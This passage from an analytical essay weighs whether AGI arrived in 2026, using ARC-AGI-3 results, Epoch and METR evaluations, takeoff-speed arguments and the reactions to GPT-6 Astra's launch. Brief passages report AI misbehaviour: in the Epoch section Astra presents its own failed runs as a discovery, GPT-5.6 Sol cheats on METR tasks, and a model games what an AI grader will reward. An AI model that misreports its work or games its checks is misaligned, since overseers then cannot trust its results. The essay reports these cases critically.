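| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score varies by 45 points with the level of effort when it can't keep its reasoning, but barely changes when it can. This suggests that its main difficulty in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had already worked out. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of making the same two changes for that model.

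The higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. OpenAI also says the changes don't specifically target this test. The lower score still matters because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model must decide for itself what to write down.

ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems. It tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. Exhaustive trial and error would have taken far more actions, so the result is good evidence that Astra was working out the rules.

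Astra's notes support the same conclusion. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they moved and which actions to take in what order. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun argued that language models can't build a world model that connects cause and effect (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Astra built something very like one, though only in games where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and LeCun's main concern is the physical world. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, though some industry leaders did.

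Roitblat's general objection to ARC, made about its first version, is that developers could have people solve a vast number of possible puzzles and then train a model to repeat the solutions. Practice on similar games may have helped Astra, but memorised answers wouldn't explain why it wrote down rules for unfamiliar games and then used them to plan.

### Work that needs judgement

Astra did much worse on tests that resemble office work. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's figures.

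| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Academic | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

One model solves nearly all of a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but scores 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Critics of present methods would expect such uneven ability, but not necessarily that the AutomationBench score would more than double from one model to the next. The rise of less than six points on Agents' Last Exam, a test meant to cover the whole economy, fits their view better.

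Scores were even lower on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from fields where it expects AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12 per cent at the start of November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). This is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because the makers of a new test usually want it to be hard for existing models, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 had been lower still in May.

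The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own jobs. In February one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI some of his tasks. It failed them all, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65 per cent.

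Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI could do about two-thirds of it. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer's chart was clean.

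By 17 November both companies had newer models, and Epoch repeated the exercise. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

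These trials are the best evidence for the premise, because the models failed at tasks that nobody had simplified for them. However, the trials come from a single organisation of specialists. Most adults couldn't design a research graphic or run an AI experiment to Epoch's standard, so a machine could fail these trials and still be an AGI on a definition that compares it with a typical adult. Epoch also hasn't found a fixed barrier. It dropped one basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

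Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Training may explain part of this gap. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or working code, but they have no comparable check for whether a chart is elegant or a research idea is worth pursuing. If they use another AI as the judge, the model may learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, and that it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble telling what the user wanted.

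How easy answers are to check can't explain the whole pattern, however. Software is also fairly easy to check, yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index while trailing Fable 5.1 on the software index by 164 to 167. Each company's training choices also seem to matter, and a company can change those without inventing a new method.

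### Learning after training

Developers normally fix a language model's parameters when training ends. The model can use what people tell it for the rest of a conversation, but this doesn't change its parameters. A system capable of continual learning would keep improving through experience after release, as a new employee does on the job.

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models learn from experience. Models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and a system that learns from its mistakes should do better in later games. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported little evidence of such learning. This was before Astra's release, so it may no longer describe the best systems.

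Rapid progress at a game doesn't necessarily mean that any single model learns from playing it. In the spring of 2026, even the strongest models had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Six months later, according to Mantell and Stewart, they won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. If the improvement came from new models, it shows that developers learned how to build better players, though any one of those models might have played a hundred games without getting better.

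Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 lies somewhere in between. Astra learned quickly from experience within a game, but the rules of these games fit into a few lines of notation, and it didn't have to carry a skill over from one week's work to the next.

Developers are trying to give models a lasting memory without changing their parameters. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, long sessions used to depend on summaries, which could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. Astra can now keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work for details the notes missed. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call this a contortion, since it uses good search to compensate for weak memory. But if a system with such notes improved from game to game as fast as a person, an employer would hardly care where it stored what it had learned. The harder cases are skills that people struggle to put into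 words, such as knowing when a chart looks cluttered.

### What researchers believe

The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, found that about 76 per cent of the AI researchers who responded to its survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the proofs and scores of 2026, so some may have changed their minds. The question was also narrower than whether present methods lead to AGI, because a researcher can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect current research to supply the rest.

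Surveys about dates are even less direct evidence about present methods, because someone who expects human-level machines in 2047 may expect them to use methods that nobody has invented yet. The surveys do show how quickly expert opinion can move. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

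Kahn reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. Hassabis listed what was missing: the ability to learn from a few examples, learn continually, remember things for longer, and reason and plan better. He thinks AGI also has to match the highest human creativity. In science, that means proving important conjectures and also coming up with them, which he considers much harder.

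Later results show more progress on some items on this list than on others. Astra learned unfamiliar games from little experience and planned well in them, and the proofs are strong evidence of better reasoning. Long-term memory has improved if searchable notes count, but there is still no clear evidence of continual learning. In the famous cases, people had made the conjectures that the machines proved.

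Hassabis nevertheless gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the decade, so he presumably thought that someone was working on the missing breakthroughs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more confident at the same meeting, predicting that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Both men lead companies that sell AI, but they disagree about how much is missing, so commercial interest can't fully explain their views.

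### Which methods count as current

The meaning of "current methods" keeps changing, which complicates the debate. In 2025 critics were mostly discussing large language models that learn from text and then receive further training. By September 2026 the leading systems could also keep their reasoning between requests, write their own tools and work in teams of thousands. The design of the network may have changed as well. Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped", which usually means that data passes through some layers more than once before the model answers.

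Suppose that in 2029 a successor to Astra learns continually and can do any desk job. A critic could say that continual learning was the missing breakthrough and that the old methods had failed, as predicted. A developer could reply that the new system was still a neural network trained by gradient descent, so the old methods had worked. The two might agree about every detail of how the system worked and disagree only about whether it counted as a new method. Historians could have the same argument about whether backpropagation continued research on perceptrons or replaced it.

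The premise that present methods won't lead to AGI could mean only that scaling up the exact designs of 2026 won't produce it. This may well be true, but it matters little because developers plan to change those designs. The premise could also mean that no research using neural networks will lead to AGI. That would be important if true, but it would also rule out LeCun's own project, and the evidence available in 2026 is far too weak to support it.

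A more useful, intermediate reading is that AGI requires at least one discovery as important as backpropagation and that no group is close to making it. The lack of evidence of continual learning supports this claim, but only weakly, because many researchers are working on the problem and people outside a laboratory may not hear about a discovery until a product depends on it.

### Results that would settle the matter

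Researchers could test the claim about learning by giving a system and a group of beginners the same 30 attempts at a complex new game, without letting the developers retrain the system along the way. If the system improved as much as the people and then transferred what it had learned to a related game, the premise would lose one of its main supports. The premise would become much more credible if several generations of models kept getting better at mathematics while none improved with practice.

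To test whether machines can find their own problems, someone could give a system a field of mathematics without naming a problem in it. Mathematicians would then read its conjectures mixed with people's, without knowing which were which, and choose those worth a year's work. The organisers would have to publish the prompts and all other human input, or Roitblat could reasonably suspect that somebody had done the difficult part in advance.

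A larger trial modelled on Epoch's could test judgement at work. Several dozen employers in different industries could each choose tasks after the developers had finished training a system, then grade the results by the standards they apply to staff. Including some ordinary jobs would keep the trial from testing only whether AI can replace specialists.

Success in all three would refute the premise for that system's methods. Failure could only make the premise more likely, because the next idea might work. Critics and developers should also agree in advance on which changes, such as letting parameters keep changing after release, would make a present method count as a new one.

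## Whether AGI could still come suddenly, and how long the doubt would last otherwise

Kapoor and Narayanan expect no unmistakable arrival of AGI, and Altman expects a smooth curve. Both would be wrong if there were a discontinuity, a jump in ability much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. If a laboratory went within a week from a useful assistant to a machine that outperformed people at everything, hardly anyone would consider the date of arrival vague. Such a jump might happen because AI starts to improve itself, or because somebody finds a missing idea that has no effect until it is complete.

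### Chain reactions and missing ideas

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, somebody will usually have built one that does it slightly less well, and that the weaker machine will already be worth a lot. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The economy now takes more than 20 years to double, and even his gradual scenario would mean faster growth than any in history.

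Christiano also considered the objection that progress will suddenly speed up once people leave the research process altogether. He thought that by then people would be adding only a little to what the machines could do alone, so their departure wouldn't cause a sudden jump.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive more abruptly. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reactor's output began to double every two minutes, even though the last layer was much like the ones before it.

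The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose each improvement lets an AI find *r* further improvements on average. If *r* is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and then the process stops. If *r* is 0.99, the total is 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. So even a small, smooth rise in *r* could greatly increase the number of improvements.

But these calculations also partly support Christiano. A process that turned every improvement into 100 would have transformed AI research before it reached the critical point. People can also foresee a sudden change if they measure the right thing. Fermi wasn't surprised by his reactor, because he had taken measurements as it grew and worked out in advance which layer would make it critical.

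Roitblat expects jumps because an insight may have no useful half-way form, and this reason doesn't require machines that improve themselves. He compares AI research with the theory that evolution proceeds in bursts, and doubts that anyone could check off the necessary abilities one by one. His view conflicts with Christiano's assumption that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe how such a discovery could produce AGI almost at once. By then, computers and programs might have a great deal of unused potential, and one new technique that needs few resources could release it. Levin and Maas would find this surprising, because the Manhattan Project, the moon landings and the Human Genome Project all needed large-scale engineering. However, they chose these precedents from famous large projects, so the list was unlikely to include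 a breakthrough that needed few resources.

They thought it more likely that AGI research would reach a "runway", a stage at which the theory is clear enough that building AGI takes only money and engineers. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and they took this as a sign that nobody had reached the runway. Some laboratories now have such budgets, though investors could be wrong about how close AGI is.

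### Jumps in older technologies

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a study of how often technologies improve suddenly. The study covered nearly 40 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same level. They called ten years' progress in one step a substantial discontinuity and a hundred years' progress a large one.

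They found ten events that clearly represented more than a hundred years' worth of progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the steamship *Great Eastern* and the first nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy released per unit of weight. But nuclear weapons didn't clearly improve on the energy available per dollar, so whether they count as a discontinuity may depend on the measure.

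About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. That overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers mostly looked at trends that people had suggested as likely examples. Averaged over the length of the trends, large jumps came about once in a thousand years. The study therefore supports Christiano's view of what usually happens, but exceptions do occur, and we can't tell from the study whether AGI will be one.

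### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Language models provide more direct evidence, though researchers disagree about what it means. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the 13-billion-parameter version did noticeably better. Nobody could have predicted this improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

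Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the grader accepts only a perfect answer, the model's score is *p*¹⁰, as the table shows.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
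|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when every symbol in a long answer is right, a model whose accuracy on each symbol rises steadily from 50 to 80 per cent still seems to be failing, and then seems to learn very quickly. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the performance curve became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

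Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that, even with smoother scoring rules, models did no better than chance on some tests until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. Even a real jump can be predictable, though. Also in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues predicted when larger models would acquire an ability by giving extra training on particular tasks to smaller models, which had been trained with up to a quarter of the computing power.

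An all-or-nothing score can be appropriate, since a bridge design with one serious error is useless. A definition of AGI that requires success at every item on a long list is also all-or-nothing, so a steadily improving system will look far from AGI until shortly before it qualifies.

### How long a task AI can complete

Scores on most tests stop at 100 per cent, which makes it hard to see a trend over many years. The evaluation group METR uses a measure with no upper limit, which it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives skilled professionals a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

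Pr[success] = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the system should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. It doesn't mean that the system can work for two hours, and the system usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the expert.

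*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. The horizon has grown faster with more recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for its original tasks and for a revised set.

| Models included | 170 original tasks | 228 revised tasks |
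|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days (with pre-2023 models scored on the original tasks) |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend seems to have steepened, but the choice of tasks also affects the estimate. Revising the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, without any change in the models. Uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks is less worrying. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty, including for people who failed, the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

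By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, scored about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

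Cheating makes the latest figures even less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Progress on judgement is harder to chart. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical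 arguments. However, the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations in about a year.

Results from inside AI companies are also less impressive than the trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, meaning the length of task that AI can complete, at 80 per cent reliability. Horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, because he estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of measuring them directly. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read METR's time horizons as hours of ordinary work.

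### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires AI to contribute to its own improvement, and AI now does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

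METR has tried to measure the effect at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's findings that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

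Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

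If better AI then speeds up the researchers even more, the process could compound, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This might not happen because, in her own model, ideas get harder to find, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at twice the old rate. A single doubling of the pace is therefore evidence that the feedback exists, but not that *r* has passed 1.

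Current systems also seem unable to do the research alone. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

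Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early sign of a possible discontinuity. They suggest that governments reconsider plans based on long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of this research or can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. This resembles Fermi's approach, except that the companies with the best measurements have commercial reasons to keep them private.

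### From a working day to a working year

Even if there is no discontinuity, doubt about AGI needn't last for decades. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every *d* months, and the strictest serious threshold for AGI is *k* times the loosest. The horizon has to double log₂(*k*) times to get from one to the other, so

disputed period = *d* × log₂(*k*) months.

One person might say that AGI has arrived when AI can do tasks that take an expert a working day, or 8 hours. Another might insist on a working year, or 2,000 hours. The stricter threshold is then *k* = 2,000 ÷ 8 = 250 times the looser one, which is about eight doublings. The disputed period lasts about 56 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 32 months if it doubles every four. Raising the stricter threshold to two working years would add only one more doubling.

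The formula doesn't depend on how capable AI is now. If all of METR's horizons were too long by a factor of 2.3, and horizons double every four months, AI would reach both thresholds about five months later, but the time between them wouldn't change.

METR's estimates for software tasks passed 8 hours around the start of 2026. If the two people applied their thresholds to those tasks alone, their disagreement would already have begun. It would end around September 2028 at the four-month rate or around September 2030 at the seven-month rate.

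This also shows a limitation of comparisons with older technologies. If a laboratory went from 8 hours to 2,000 overnight, everyone involved would probably think it very sudden. But at the seven-month rate, the jump would equal less than five years' progress, too little for AI Impacts to call it a substantial discontinuity.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting at four months, the eight doublings take about 23 months instead of 32. This pattern couldn't continue indefinitely, because it would require infinitely many doublings within 40 months. METR compared a curve that accelerates in this general way with a steady exponential for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That comparison came too early to include most of the acceleration at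 Anthropic.

It also assumes that every doubling is about equally hard, which isn't true even for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how hard it is to go from 8 hours to 2,000, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. A year-long project could also need abilities that shorter tasks don't test, such as deciding halfway through that the original plan was a mistake.

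The two people must also have the same reliability in mind. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability was about 12 minutes, while its agents completed nearly half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. If the two figures describe similar work, requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 shortens the horizon by a factor of about 15. That is nearly four doublings, which would take almost 16 months at one doubling every four months.

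Uneven abilities are the biggest problem for the calculation, because AI then has no single horizon. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the stricter definition requires 2,000 hours on every kind of task, and AI's horizon on the kind where it lags most is a hundredth of its horizon on software. The effective *k* is then 250 × 100 = 25,000, or 14.6 doublings.

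| Doubling time | Both thresholds on the same tasks | Stricter threshold includes tasks 100 times behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 56 months | 102 months |
| 4 months | 32 months | 58 months |
| 89 days | 23 months | 43 months |

The last column still depends on AI improving as fast at the slowest tasks as at software. If AI's horizon on those tasks doubled only once a year, the disputed period would last more than 14 years. If progress on some of them depends on one of Roitblat's missing insights, the horizon might barely grow for years and then pass the stricter threshold within months. The length of the dispute would then depend on when somebody had that insight, which can't be predicted from a doubling time.

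## What happened when people had to say whether AGI had arrived

The dispute over whether AGI had arrived became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era", and the head of the company that supplies its chips announced that AGI was here.

### The launch of Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefed reporters on 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra was released. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once predicted AGI would arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

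In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that he and his colleagues had at first expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check this claim, since it is about how other people use the word, but it doesn't specify Brockman's own threshold.

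Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there. Huang also wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more.

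Huang had also declared on a podcast in March that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a test he didn't mention in September. TechSpot (2026) adds that he had also cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw in March.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which it attributes to the company's charter. But the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The Substack newsletter enlightenedspectator traces "generally smarter than humans" to a 2023 post by Sam Altman. Even if Brockman had that phrase in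 mind, the clairvoyant would have to ask what "generally smarter" means.

### The replies

ARC Prize had the best evidence in Astra's favour, since Astra had won nearly all of ARC Prize's games when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. One of its founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence.

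ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", but the definition doesn't specify whether efficiency is measured in actions, money or energy. Whether Astra was as efficient as people depends on that choice, because it usually needed fewer actions but cost more. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78, before bonuses, for each game they attempted. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if the run had covered all 135 games ARC Prize has made.

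Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported two objections that seem similar but work differently. One came from Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, who said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". His objection therefore included a standard and a prediction that other people could test. The standard is close to Chollet's and just as strict.

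Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought "smarter than humans" was too vague to measure, and she asked why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence. She didn't believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either. Her argument supports, at most, the conclusion that what Brockman said was too vague to be right or wrong.

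The AGI Society tried to supply the missing standard by comparing Astra with tests researchers had proposed. Besides Turing's game, these include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't account for, and the Coffee Test, in which it has to make coffee in a house it has never seen. In Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, it has to do the jobs people are paid to do. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence. It also warned against crediting Astra with what OpenAI's other systems had done, such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

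The comparison doesn't refute Huang, because a test that nobody has run doesn't count as a failure for Astra. But the comparison does show how much he would have had to find out to know he was right.

The AI critic Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up earlier. They include mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make "a well-educated adult" tangible, but very few well-educated adults could write that screenplay, and the tasks together describe the best abilities found across a whole population.

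At least one organisation, Forrester, stated its criteria and concluded that AGI had arrived. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges systems by whether they build tools, teach themselves and collaborate, and it puts Astra "just barely" over the threshold on two of the three. Forrester concedes that Astra loses what it learns when the session ends, but counts this as just enough self-learning. Demis Hassabis, who thinks AGI requires continual learning, could conclude from the same facts that Astra is not AGI.

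### People who think it came earlier

Years before Brockman and Huang made their claims, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed. Musser explains their reasoning, which Agüera y Arcas still defends, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. They argue that generality and skill are separate dimensions of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Developers trained them only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so the models could do things that nobody had trained them to do.

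Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. In people, language and reasoning are separable, since someone with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language models have no such separation, so the range of tasks one can give them is open-ended.

Agüera y Arcas seems right that current chatbots attempt a far wider range of tasks than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. But a system that attempts anything may do much of it badly, and most definitions of AGI also require something like human skill. DeepMind's levels of AGI cover both range and skill. In 2023, Morris and colleagues used them to rate ChatGPT as "Emerging" AGI and no system as "Competent". Agüera y Arcas could accept those ratings and would need to change, at most, the label he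 uses.

Even within OpenAI, Astra wasn't the only candidate. In a conversation published a month before Astra came out, the company's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, explained why he thought society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*).

Early in 2026, people on X were already calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI. Todd argued in a reply that the systems of the time were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, fell for scams when they ran a vending machine, and couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week. His point about web navigation dated quickly, since operating a computer was one of Astra's main selling points by September. His point about learning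 from experience has held up better.

Todd also answers people who say that the raw intelligence already exists and only needs the right software around it. He thinks some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that building the software is a large part of the challenge, so AGI doesn't exist yet if nobody has built it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly support both sides. The software around the model made a difference of 37 points, as his opponents would expect, but somebody had to write that software first, which fits Todd's view that building it is part of the challenge.

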